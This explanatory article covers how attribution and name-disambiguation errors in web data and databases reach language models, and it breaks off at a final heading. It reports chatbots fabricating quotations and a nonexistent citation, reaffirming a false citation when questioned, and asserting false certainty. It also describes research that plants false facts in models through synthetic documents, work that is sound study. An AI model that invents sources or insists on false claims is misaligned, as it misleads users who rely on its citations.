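# How attribution and metadata errors in web corpora shape what language models say about sources

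## What attribution errors are and how they reach a language model

An attribution is a statement that links a text, quotation, work or claim to its author or source. Many attributions on the web are wrong. For example, a page may name the wrong author, a database may merge two people who share a name, or a reference may give the wrong year. Sometimes the mistake is in the metadata, which is information about a document, such as its author, title, date, publisher, address or licence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that other programs have gathered from the web, including its mistakes. A wrong attribution that reproduces a specific mistake in that text is an inherited error. Models also produce wrong attributions that match nothing in their training text. These are invented errors, and a reader cannot distinguish them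 from inherited ones by looking at the answer alone.

### A line by Santayana

"Only the dead have seen the end of war" is widely attributed to Plato, but the Spanish-American philosopher George Santayana published it in 1922. Santayana scholars at IUPUI in Indianapolis place it in the essay "Tipperary", in *Soliloquies in England and Later Soliloquies*. Check Your Fact's *Did Plato Say ‘Only The Dead Have Seen The End Of War’?* (2019) shows that the words "Only the dead are safe" come just before it in the book. The fact-checkers found no record of the expression in Plato's complete works.

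It is unclear who first attributed the line to Plato. Suzanne (2002), in *Did Plato write "Only the dead have seen the end of war"?*, collected examples of its use. General Douglas MacArthur credited it to Plato in a 1962 speech, the Imperial War Museum in London has it on a wall with Plato's name, and Ridley Scott opened the 2001 film *Black Hawk Down* with it. Michael Takiff, a writer who had come across the line in a soldier's letter from Vietnam, told Suzanne that MacArthur almost certainly made it popular among American soldiers, but doubted that the attribution started with him. The museum's inscription could predate the speech, since the museum had occupied its building since 1936.

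The web now has pages attributing the line to Plato and pages attributing it to Santayana. Quotewise's *Only the dead have seen the end of war* has Santayana's name under the line. An article on the defence news site 19FortyFive explains that the line is Santayana's, but also prints it beside the words "Plato (or not?)". A human reader takes that as a correction, but a program that only registers which names appear near which words treats it as another page linking the line to Plato.

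The line also became a test question in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of misconceptions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes a method that shifts a model's internal activity while it is answering, and reports one model's answers to this question. The model normally answered that Plato said the line, but with the shift it answered that people often attribute the line to Plato although it is in none of his works. The corrected answer still did not name Santayana. The model may have stored the correction all along, or the method may simply have made it more likely to deny things, since it also produced many false denials, such as that New Zealand has never banned a video game.

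### Kinds of error

Misattribution is crediting a real text or saying to the wrong person. Santayana's words have been credited to others, and many people credit him with "The earth has music for those who listen", which the researcher Randolph Wagner traced in 2014 to a poem by Reginald Holmes in a 1955 book.

Conflation means treating the records of two people or works as one. Suppose two chemists both publish as J. Wang and a database gives them a single profile. The name on every paper is right, but the profile combines two people's careers. A split record occurs when one person has two or more records. Santayana was born Jorge Agustín Nicolás Ruiz de Santayana y Borrás, and his alternative names on Quotewise include spellings that differ by a single letter or an accent. A program that compared names letter by letter would treat these spellings as different people.

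A garbled reference points to a real work but gets a detail wrong. The blog post *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023) reports that ChatGPT supplied quotations with page numbers and attributed them to a real book. It placed one quotation on page 97 of the book, which has only 68 pages. The more serious error was that none of the quotations appeared in the book. A phantom reference cites a work that does not exist. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *False Citation of Nonexistent Article + Fabricated Expert Quote Hallucinations*, a user describes ChatGPT citing an article that Vox never published and reaffirming the citation when questioned. This is a clear example of a phantom reference, though one user's complaint is weak evidence of how often they occur.

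Wrong dates are often more harmful than they look. Suzanne quotes a note by Bill Thayer, who put MacArthur's speech online, which says that the line reappeared in Santayana's *The Life of Reason*, "a book published in 1953". The first volume came out in 1905, and 1953 is presumably the date of a later edition. Thayer reasoned that MacArthur would very likely have noticed a book published during the Korean War, so the wrong date became a premise in his argument about where the misattribution came from.

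### From web page to probability

Builders of a training corpus start with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes such collections, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on a filtered version. The builders then extract the text, removing menus, advertisements and code and keeping what looks like the main text. On quotation pages, the author's name often sits in its own element below the quotation, with another quotation right after it, so careless extraction can drop the name or leave it beside the wrong quotation. Extraction can also remove much other information about the source.

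Filtering then discards spam, pages in unwanted languages, and text that a rule or a classifier scores as poor. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) points out that existing filters look for overt problems such as spam or toxicity and cannot detect a plausible statement that contradicts an established fact. A sentence about war wrongly credited to Plato can pass these filters because it is clean, fluent English. Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly so. It commonly compares whole documents or long passages, so fifty quotation pages with the same line among different quotations can pass as fifty separate documents. Finally, tokenising cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number.

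Training consists of predicting the next token, over and over. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that came next in the text. Suppose the line about war appears 100 times with a name after it, 80 times Plato and 20 times Santayana, and each name is one token. If the model gives Plato probability $q$ and Santayana $1-q$, its average loss on the name is $-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.8$. So the model's probabilities come to match the proportions in the text. But a system that always outputs the most probable token will answer "Plato" every time, even though the name was Santayana in 20 of the 100 cases.

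Real training is more complicated than this toy case. The line appears in many contexts, and Santayana may be the likelier name after a scholarly preamble and Plato after a motivational one. Developers also train models further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, which changes the probabilities again. Still, the toy case shows how a model can give a false answer without any malfunction. Lin and colleagues call a false answer with high likelihood on the training distribution an "imitative falsehood". They contrast it with a failure to learn the distribution well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. They also note that the wording or style of a question can cause a false answer from a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

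An imitative falsehood is close to an inherited error but has a looser definition. An inherited error matches a mistake somewhere in the training text, while an imitative falsehood only has to be a false answer that is likely given that text as a whole. A model could therefore attribute a grave sentence about war to Plato even if no page it trained on did, because the sentence sounds like an ancient philosopher and Plato is the one most people would name.

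### Answers from weights and answers from documents

An answer that a model produces from its weights alone, without looking anything up, is called a parametric answer. Many chatbots can also search the web or a database first and give the model the documents they find along with the question, which produces a retrieved answer. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two conditions. In one, the model receives only a quotation. In the other, it also receives five quotations with their authors, one of which is always the same quotation with its correct author.

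They also varied the question, asking either directly for the author or for a short summary of the context in which someone wrote the words. GPT-5.1 named Alice Walker as the author of one quotation when asked directly, but left her out when asked about the context. A model's omission of an author is therefore weak evidence that it can't name them.

Retrieval changes where wrong attributions arise but doesn't eliminate them. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes search tools that gave definite wrong answers when they could have declined to answer. The retrieved documents may also disagree. A worked example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes two texts about the saying that a pessimist sees difficulty in every opportunity. One credits Winston Churchill, and the other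 credits the Rev. F. W. Cole, president of the Cardiff Free Church Council. The example treats the conflict as a reason to reject the claim that Churchill said it, though conflict alone is a weak reason. Knowing which text is older would help, but if the snippets reach the model without their dates, it has little basis for choosing between them.

Users often cannot tell which kind of answer they have received. In *Adventures With AI*, Wiener (2026) describes saving a passage about protests in Minnesota without noting its source, then asking several chatbots where it came from. Microsoft's Copilot replied that no record of the sentence or anything close to it existed anywhere. Anthropic's Claude replied that it could not find the quotation, which might be a paraphrase or a misattribution. Wiener had copied the words from somewhere, so Copilot's answer was almost certainly false. If Copilot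 searched at all, it treated not finding the sentence as meaning that no record existed.

### What counts as a model's belief

"Model belief" here means an answer that a model gives consistently across wordings and relies on in further reasoning. The term does not imply an inner life. A single wrong answer may be a fluke of wording or random sampling, so identifying a model belief requires testing whether the answer survives rephrasing and challenge, and whether the model uses it when the question is about something else.

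Rephrasing or translating a question can change a model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on questions and their paraphrases, with random sampling switched off. The models frequently answered the original correctly but failed on an equivalent version, and some did the reverse. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models in several languages who deserved credit for disputed inventions. The language could change whom they named, although it hardly mattered for someone as famous as Marconi.

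Churina and colleagues measure belief from the probabilities directly, as a preference between a true answer and a false one. For the line about war and a question $x$ asking who said it, their measure would be

$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{Santayana} \mid x) - \log p(\text{Plato} \mid x),$$

where each term adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the name. Above zero, the model prefers Santayana, and below zero, Plato. This picks up shifts that are too small to change the visible answer. It has drawbacks for authorship, however. The model might prefer Santayana to Plato and still say Einstein. Probability also divides among "Santayana", "George Santayana" and "the philosopher Santayana", while Plato has only one usual form, and each extra token in a name lowers its total. Most of the answers that Churina and colleagues used were single tokens, such as the capital of France, so the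 trouble is small for them. It would be considerable for a list of authors.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to go beyond preference. The researchers planted false facts in models and measured what they call belief depth. One planted fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. To see whether the model used the fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether the fact held up, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity,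 to tell true statements from false ones, and checked whether the probes classified the planted fact as true.

One finding shows why a single test is not enough. When the researchers gave the model the false fact in an instruction at the start of the conversation, it used the fact in its work but often dropped it when challenged. When they trained the model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, the model usually stuck to it, unless the fact was absurd.

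To run the equivalent tests for Plato, a researcher could ask the model, without mentioning an author, how many centuries separate the line from the First World War, or have it write a lecture on Greek attitudes to war and check whether the line appears. The researcher could then tell the model that the line is not in the dialogues and check whether it still attributes the line to Plato.

Even a full set of such tests leaves much uncertain. Slocum and colleagues report that a model can show a belief in one setting and not in another. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probe results also need careful interpretation, since a planted fact may look different inside the model because the synthetic documents had an odd style, which would not show that the model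 disbelieves it. The experiments covered isolated facts, and another language model graded the answers in the behavioural tests and discarded the ambiguous ones.

The largest gap for studying inherited errors is that belief depth does not show where a belief came from. Some of the false statements were so plausible that the untouched model already favoured them. The same could happen with authors, since Berman and colleagues found that models identify famous authors more reliably than obscure ones, probably because famous names appear more often in training text. A model may firmly attribute a line to Plato because its training data repeated that attribution many times, or because Plato is a good guess. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model with one that was not trained on the error, or searching the training data.

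### Five links

An inherited error has to travel a certain route:

1. Someone makes the error.
2. Others copy it.
3. At least one copy survives corpus building.
4. Training raises the probability of the wrong answer.
5. The model asserts it to a user.

If an attribution error is stopped before training, the model cannot inherit it, although it can still produce the same error independently. An error could in principle reach the model without being copied, since a model may learn something from one page, but copies give the error more chances to survive filtering and more weight in training. A model may also learn an error without repeating it. For example, it may have learned "Plato" and still answer "Santayana" because of later training, a retrieved document, or the wording of the question.

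For Santayana's line, the evidence is good on copying and on assertion. It is poor on the first link, and for the two links in between, the model's answer is at best a hint. This pattern is typical because copies and answers are public, while the training data and weights of many commercial models are not. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, explains AI errors in general by comparing the stages of a system to slices of Swiss cheese, with a wrong output wherever the holes line up. This comparison suits invented errors better than the chain does, since a flaw at one stage can be unrelated to a flaw at another. An inherited error requires one particular mistake to pass through every stage.

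Attribution errors made by a language model can also enter the web and reach later models. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, reports that Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained several fabricated and misattributed quotations that came from ChatGPT and Claude. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and is working with editors to correct future editions. Anyone who repeats these quotations from an uncorrected copy spreads the errors under a human author's name, and a later model may then learn them from the web.

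## Record linkage theory: how two people become one record

Many false attributions start in a database before they reach the web. Library catalogues, citation indexes and hospital registers take in records from many suppliers, often without a number that identifies the person, so a program has to match records to people. Statisticians call this task record linkage. Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) set out what is still the standard approach. Their theory also explains how a program can combine two people's records into one even when its calculations are correct.

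### Comparing two records

Fellegi and Sunter take two files and consider every pair made of one record from each. A pair is a match if both records describe the same person. Few pairs are matches. Two files of 100,000 records each make 10 billion pairs, of which at most 100,000 can be matches if nobody appears twice in a file.

The program cannot observe whether a pair is a match. It observes a comparison vector, $\gamma$, which is a list of codes for how the fields compare, such as "surname agrees and is Brown" or "city agrees but street does not". Each possible vector has two probabilities:

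$$m(\gamma) = P(\gamma \mid \text{same person}), \qquad u(\gamma) = P(\gamma \mid \text{different people}).$$

For agreement on a single field, $m$ mostly measures data quality, since typing errors and changes of name pull it below 1. The other probability, $u$, measures coincidence. Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, gives month of birth as an example: two strangers share one about 1 time in 12. The weight of an agreement is

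$$w = \log_2 \frac{m}{u},$$

so each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together. If $m$ for month of birth is 0.95, agreement has a weight of 3.5. Disagreement has the weight $\log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}$, here −4.2. The program adds up the weights of all the fields and compares the total with two thresholds. Above the upper one it links the records, and below the lower one it keeps them apart. Pairs in between go to a clerk for review, which is expensive. Resnick doubts that clerks do better than the weights unless they bring in new information.

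Fellegi and Sunter proved that, among all rules that wrongly link a share $\mu$ of non-matches and wrongly reject a share $\lambda$ of matches, this rule sends the fewest pairs to review. Linking every pair with vector $\gamma$ adds $u(\gamma)$ to the share of non-matches wrongly linked and $m(\gamma)$ to the share of matches correctly linked. The program therefore links the most matches within the limit $\mu$ by starting with the highest $m/u$ and working down. Similarly, it rejects the most non-matches within the limit $\lambda$ by starting with the lowest $m/u$ and working up.

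The theorem assumes that $m$ and $u$ are known. It also doesn't account for how common matches are, because each error rate is a share of either the matches or the non-matches. If there are 10,000 non-matches for every match, the program will make about one false link for every true match in the files, even if $\mu$ is only 0.0001.

To avoid comparing all 10 billion pairs, Fellegi and Sunter suggest dividing the files into blocks, for example by Soundex, a code that groups surnames that sound alike, and comparing records only within a block. This reduces false links but makes split records more likely. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name, so a record that lists Santayana under "Ruiz" would never be compared with those under "Santayana".

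### Two papers by J. Wang

To calculate the probability that one person wrote two chemistry papers with the same author name, a linkage program needs the prior odds of a match, which it multiplies by $m/u$ for each field in the records. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free linkage program Splink, gives this version of the calculation.

Let the prior odds be 1 in 10,000. Agreement on field of study has $m = 0.9$, since some authors change fields, and $u = 0.1$. Agreement on name has $m = 0.95$. If the name is rare, with $u = 0.00001$, then

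$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.95}{0.00001} = 0.0001 \times 9 \times 95{,}000 = 85.5,$$

and the probability of a match is $85.5 / 86.5 \approx 0.99$. If the name is common, with $u = 0.01$, then

$$\text{odds} = 0.0001 \times 9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} = 0.0001 \times 9 \times 95 = 0.0855,$$

and the probability is $0.0855 / 1.0855 \approx 0.08$. Now suppose the program doesn't distinguish between names and uses an average $u$ of 0.0001 for all of them:

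$$\text{odds} = 0.0001 \times 9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.0001} = 0.0001 \times 9 \times 9{,}500 = 8.55.$$

The probability comes out at $8.55 / 9.55 \approx 0.90$ for every name. The same results in weights are:

| | Rare name | Common name | Average $u$ for every name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −13.3 | −13.3 | −13.3 |
| Field agrees | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Name agrees | +16.5 | +6.6 | +13.2 |
| Total | 6.4 | −3.5 | 3.1 |
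| Probability of a match | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

If the program links every pair with a computed probability above 0.85, it merges the two J. Wangs, whose probability is 0.90. That figure implies about 10 false links per 100 such pairs, but about 92 are false. Raising the threshold to 0.95 prevents these merges, but the program also fails to link the records with the rare name, for which it computed the same 0.90. No threshold can separate the two cases, because averaging $u$ removed the information that distinguishes them.

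Chance agreements are also concentrated among common names, where the average is too low and the damage is worst. If a share $p$ of authors has a given name, chance agreements on it make up about $p^2$ of all pairs, so a name that is a thousand times as common produces a million times as many chance agreements.

Real databases contain both kinds of error. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) cites a count in which the most prolific author in science was a Wang with 11 papers a day, because the profile combined hundreds of people. It also describes scholars whose work is split across several profiles, including some who changed fields. Changing fields can cause this because, in the example, a rare name with different fields gives odds of only $0.0001 \times 95{,}000 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.06$. The program can then do little better than a coin toss at deciding whether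 the two papers have the same author.

### Weights that depend on the name

Fellegi and Sunter already proposed the remedy, which is to give each name its own weight. If a share $p$ of the people in both files has a certain name, two records of the same person both carry it with probability of about $p$, and two records of different people both carry it with probability of about $p^2$. The ratio is $1/p$. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, a match on a name that one person in 100,000 has therefore adds 16.6 points, and a match on a name that one in 100 has adds 6.6.

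Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested name-specific weights at the US Census Bureau on two Los Angeles files of 20,000 records each. The number of links rose from 12,455 to 13,136, mainly because pairs with rare names moved out of the review zone. Winkler did not know which pairs were true matches and set the thresholds by judgment, so the test shows fewer undecided pairs but does not measure how many people were wrongly merged. On a pair of St Louis files with many missing entries, matching did badly with or without name-specific weights, and using them sent more pairs to review (269 instead of 157).

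Name frequencies also change over time. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, studied the short names that researchers put at the start of paper titles, such as PRISM, which 148 AI papers share. Two papers with such names were about 4.5 times as likely to have the same one in 2026 as in 2020–2022. This probability is the average $u$ for paper titles, so a program that still used the old figure would overstate the odds of a match by the same factor.

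### When agreements are not independent

Adding weights is valid only if the fields are independent among matches and among non-matches. Resnick points out that they often aren't. First names and surnames both vary by ethnicity, so two strangers who share a surname are more likely than other strangers to share a first name. People in one household share a surname and an address.

Suppose 1 in 100 pairs of strangers share a surname and 1 in 100 share a first name. If the two were independent, 1 pair in 10,000 would share both. But if 1 in 20 of the pairs with the same surname also share a first name, the true figure is 1 in 2,000, and a program that assumes independence overstates the odds of a match fivefold. Resnick adds a correction for each pair of fields. In a test on simulated pairs, this raised the $R^2$ between predicted and actual match rates only slightly, from 0.968 to 0.974.

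Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be "quite robust against departures from independence" if the files had enough identifying information. Author records may not meet that condition, because they may have only a surname, an initial, a title and a list of coauthors. Shared coauthors are a good clue that two records belong to the same person, but different people in the same laboratory also share coauthors, a field and an address.

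Language models used as linkers can make this mistake too. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, gave two Claude models pairs of authors with the same surname and first initial and at least two shared coauthors. The models agreed with high confidence that seven pairs were the same person. They were wrong about one pair, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who have clearly different given names but apparently worked in the same laboratory.

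### From pairs to clusters

The theorem applies to pairs of records, so a database needs another step to build profiles. A simple method is to chain the links, so that if record A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one profile. Chaining can join records that the pairwise step would keep separate. For example, a program might never link Jing Wang to Jun Wang directly, because the given names disagree. But a paper signed "J. Wang" is compatible with both, and if it links to each of them, their profiles merge.

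The risk grows with the size of the profiles. Two authors with 40 and 60 papers have 2,400 pairs of papers between them, and one false link is enough to merge everything. If each pair had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of being wrongly linked, the chance of a merger would be

$$1 - 0.999^{2400} \approx 0.91.$$

Errors in real data are correlated, so the exact figure means little, but a pairwise error rate that looks low can still produce very poor profiles. A program can require several links before merging two large groups, or block a merge when the groups' records contradict each other. Either safeguard will leave more split records.

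Once a merged profile is public, other sites can copy it, and each copy looks like confirmation. A merged profile can also mislead people who study language models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li compared how often models recognised researchers with the researchers' citation counts in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. The profiles of at least two researchers included citations that belonged to namesakes in other fields, so these researchers seemed highly cited even though the models barely recognised them.

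### Does a language model link records?

A language model has no files to compare, no explicit match step and no thresholds. Still, what it writes about J. Wang depends on whether it treats two mentions of the name as one person or two. The loss that training minimises gives some idea of what a perfect predictor would do. Let $n$ be a name with several bearers $b$, and $c$ the rest of the text so far. The best prediction for the next word $x$ is

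$$p(x \mid n, c) = \sum_b p(b \mid n, c)\; p(x \mid b, n, c),$$

an average over the bearers, weighted by how likely each one is in that context. Suppose one chemist called J. Wang works in Leeds and accounts for 90 documents, and another works in Osaka and accounts for 10. If the context fits both, the best prediction for the city follows those proportions, as it did for Plato and Santayana. Once the text says "Osaka", however, nearly all the weight should move to the second chemist, and the details that follow should be about that person.

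A perfect predictor would therefore often write about the better-documented of two people who share a name, but it would not mix their careers unless the training text contained a profile in which a database had already merged them. Predicting that text well includes predicting the merger.

By analogy with record linkage, conflation should be most frequent for common names and for namesakes in the same field, where context helps least in telling people apart. But the theory can't establish that a trained network computes anything like these weights, or how far it falls short of a perfect predictor. A network also has no list of links that someone could inspect and correct, and it may confuse two people in one context but not in another.

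Some evidence suggests that language models separate namesakes internally. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) gave five models sentences and checked whether the internal activity for a name grouped by what the name referred to. In Llama-2 7B, Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed in the lowest layer but clearly separate by the eighth. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for things with several names, a problem that resembles a split record. When the researchers asked Llama-2 7B about organisations under their various names, it gave its most frequent answer 71% of the time if the names were similar and 39% if they were very different.

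These models are small and old, and the names included places and teams as well as people. The researchers also used the correct labels to reduce the activity to the directions that best separate the groups. A high score therefore shows that the distinction can be recovered from the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses the distinction when generating text.

### Tests on namesakes

The evidence that models confuse people with common names is only suggestive. Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames 22.6% of the time, against 44.6% for researchers with uniquely spelled names, after controlling for citations. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) repeats the finding, but takes the figure from Li's earlier paper, so it isn't independent evidence. The figure measures recognition, and a model can fail to recognise someone without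 confusing them with anyone else. Li and Shi's own test can't separate the two either, because it scores both a biography of the wrong person and an answer of "unknown" as zero. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), which asked models to list researchers' coauthors, mentions conflation of common names as a possible flaw in its results but did not test for it.

Chiang and Lee (2024) tested conflation in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They took 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, retrieved five passages for each name, and had models write a biography from the passages. One name, Dick Hanley, belonged to a swimmer born in 1936 and to an American football figure who died in 1970. Llama-2-13b-chat merged them into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Each date is correct for one of the two men, so a checker that verifies one fact at a time rates the whole biography as accurate.

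Chiang and Lee therefore also scored the biographies by a stricter rule: facts that seem to be about one person must all be true of the same person. Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models. Under the stricter rule, Llama's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama's biographies appeared to describe 1.0 person on average but contained facts about 1.7, whereas ChatGPT's appeared to describe 2.2 and contained facts about 2.3. ChatGPT's biographies usually indicated that there was more than one person. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) likewise found in *AmbigDocs* that models given documents about different people with the same name often merged those people.

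This is good evidence that a model can conflate people without any error in its sources. The Wikipedia passages were about separate people, and their titles often identified which one, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". The rates are probably out of date, since the models are from 2023. Both studies also tested answers based on retrieved documents, and answers drawn only from a model's parameters may differ. Researchers could test those by asking for biographies without supplying documents and counting the details that belong to someone else. They would need to compare people who share a name with people who have rare names and appear equally often in the training text.

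The closest evidence for the prediction about shared fields comes from search programs distinguishing papers, rather than people, that share a name. Ning and colleagues gave each program a paper's short name and three words from its abstract. When exactly two papers had that name, a keyword search picked the right one 80.0% of the time if their topics differed and 66.9% if they were on the same topic. A language model that ranked the candidate titles was right in 89.2% of all cases, including those with more than two papers, but Ning and colleagues did not split that figure by topic.

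The language model in that test had to rank every candidate and could not decline. Models that are allowed to decline can behave as if they had a review zone, though its width varies. In the transport study, Claude Sonnet judged 117 pairs of authors to be the same person where Claude Haiku did not, and the reverse happened only 5 times. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had an AI agent check matches between names in different languages. The agent mostly declined to give a verdict when several people or places shared a name. When it gave a wrong verdict, the cause was usually a namesake, such as a second village with the same name.

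## Library authority control: how catalogues keep names apart

Librarians were separating authors who share a name by hand long before linkage programs existed, and national libraries still do. For each author, a cataloguer creates an authority record, which sets one form of the name and distinguishes the author from others who share it. More than 700 libraries contribute records to a shared file that the Library of Congress maintains.

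### How a cataloguer fixes a name

The Library of Congress' *FAQs on creating (NARs)*, a guide to making name authority records, includes the example of an author called David Williamson. A cataloguer first made the record from details that the publisher sent before publication, with the heading "Williamson, D. W." The finished book had the name David Williamson and a birth in 1966 in Lynchburg, Virginia, so the cataloguer revised the record:

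- Authorised heading: Williamson, David, 1966-
- Variant form: Williamson, D. W. (David W.), 1966-

The authorised heading is the form of the name the catalogue uses for all the author's books. Cataloguers normally take it from the title page. The variant form is a cross-reference that directs readers from "D. W." to "David". The year 1966 separates this author from namesakes such as the Australian playwright David Williamson, born in 1942. If cataloguers have no date, they can add an occupation, as in "Smith, John (Pianist)", or a fuller form of the name. They cite their evidence in a separate field so that colleagues can check where the year came from.

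Headings also change when authors change their names. When Roseanne Barr began publishing as Roseanne Arnold, "Arnold, Roseanne" became the heading and "Barr, Roseanne" stayed as a cross-reference. But when cataloguers correct a wrong date or a typing error, they don't keep the wrong form, so someone who has an old copy of the heading can no longer look it up.

If a heading is incomplete, cataloguers usually leave it as it is. For example, when a cataloguer discovers the birth year of an author whose heading has no dates, they record the year and the evidence for it, but add it to the heading only if there is another reason to change the heading, such as a namesake. The Library of Congress defends this rule on the grounds that each change creates work for the libraries that use the file.

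The file still covers only a minority of names. According to Hanging Together's *Getting identifiers created for legacy names*, it has 9 million records, while WorldCat, a combined catalogue of libraries around the world, has 30 million names. Many of the names outside the file exist only as text in book descriptions.

### Several people under one heading

Sometimes a cataloguer knew that two authors with the same name were different people but had no date, middle name or other detail to tell them apart. The rules used to allow an undifferentiated name record, which put these authors under one heading. *Undifferentiated personal names* (2019), a guide from Princeton University's library, explains that such a record can be recognised by the code "b" in a fixed position and by its evidence, which is grouped by person.

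Undifferentiated records conflated people, but cataloguers created them knowingly and labelled them with a code. A program that reads the code can avoid treating the record as one person, whereas nothing marks the merged profile of two chemists called J. Wang as a mistake. The rules allowed these records because many library systems link books to authors by the text of the heading. Separate records with identical headings would have been little use to those systems, and making the headings different would have taken research or guesswork. In 2012 the shared file had about 58,000 undifferentiated records, less than 1% of the total. Chinese, Japanese and Korean names were a particular problem because names that differ in the original script can become identical in Roman letters.

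In a November 2013 notice forwarded by Lerner (2013) in *Updated DCM 008/32*, the Library of Congress told cataloguers to stop creating undifferentiated records and to stop adding people to existing ones. Cataloguers must now find an attribute that makes each heading unique, such as a profession or a period of activity. If they find none, they can decline to make a record, which avoids conflating people but leaves the name uncontrolled. RDA Toolkit's *LC-PCC policy statements for undifferentiated name indicator* (2025) shows that the ban was still in force in March 2025.

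Cataloguers split the old records as information turns up. They make a new record for each person they can identify, move the evidence to it, and note the old record's number. When only one person remains on the old record, they make a new record for that person too and delete the old one. Changing the code on the old record would be quicker, but the notice calls for a new record to help machines match and link. Presumably the danger is that other systems have stored the old number, which would change from referring to several people to referring to one.

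### Combining national files

National libraries make their own authority files, so a well-known author has many records. The Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), run by the library cooperative OCLC, groups these records. *Managing Ambiguity In VIAF* (Hickey and Toves, 2014) describes how VIAF worked in April 2014, when it had 38 million name records from 36 institutions.

The program first adds titles, publishers, co-authors and other information from library catalogues to each authority record. It then compares records with the same surname from different files. It normally links two records only if several details agree, such as the name and a title, or the birth and death dates.

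Chained links can also join records for different people. A record with only the birth year 1910 may match records for two people, one who died in 1970 and another who died in 1980. VIAF therefore starts from groups of at least three records in which every record links to every other. It then merges groups in order of link strength and checks for conflicting dates. OCLC repeated the whole calculation every month, so a record could move between clusters.

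Hickey and Toves wanted fewer than 1% of the pairs of records within VIAF's clusters to be wrong. They checked 300 random pairs and found no errors. If 1% of pairs were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so the check supports their target, but only just. The check also covers only records that VIAF had joined, so it gives no estimate of how many VIAF had wrongly left apart.

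VIAF also inherits mistakes from the libraries. If a cataloguer attaches a book to a namesake's record, the program uses the book's title as evidence about the wrong person. Libraries also disagree about pseudonyms. Some have separate records for Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, and others have one. The preferred practice in VIAF is to keep separate clusters and link them.

### Numbers for people

An identifier can distinguish people who share a name without adding anything to their names. Dempsey, in *Names and identities looking at Flann O'Brien*, describes the International Standard Name Identifier (ISNI), managed by a consortium that includes national libraries and rights organisations. ISNI assigns numbers to public identities, so a pen name such as Flann O'Brien, used by the Irish writer Brian O'Nolan, can have its own number.

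ORCID, which launched in 2012, instead has researchers register for a 16-digit number, the ORCID iD, and give it to publishers when they submit papers. OpenAlex's *ORCID* reports that about one in six authorships (one author on one paper) has an iD. The share is about 1 in 20 for papers from before 2010 and 4 in 10 for those since 2023.

An ORCID iD can also end up on the wrong person. Publishers sometimes swap the iDs of two co-authors or put one author's iD on everyone who wrote the paper. Some researchers also register twice. OpenAlex's *Recent bugs in name disambiguation* reports that importing ORCID profiles added 900,000 iDs to OpenAlex, along with the profiles' typing errors and wrong attributions. The profiles listed a researcher's papers without indicating which author on each paper was the researcher, so OpenAlex had to match the names itself and made new mistakes.

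Even a small, specialised collection needs constant work to keep names apart. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, long relied on people to assign papers to authors who share a name. According to *New Author System in the ACL Anthology* (2026), 531 of the archive's more than 122,000 names were known to belong to more than one person, and 25 people were called Yang Liu. In January 2026 the Anthology announced a system based on ORCID iDs. Authors without an iD still get a page, but it is labelled "unverified" because the papers on it may belong to several people. Libraries did something similar with undifferentiated records.

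### Profiles made by programs

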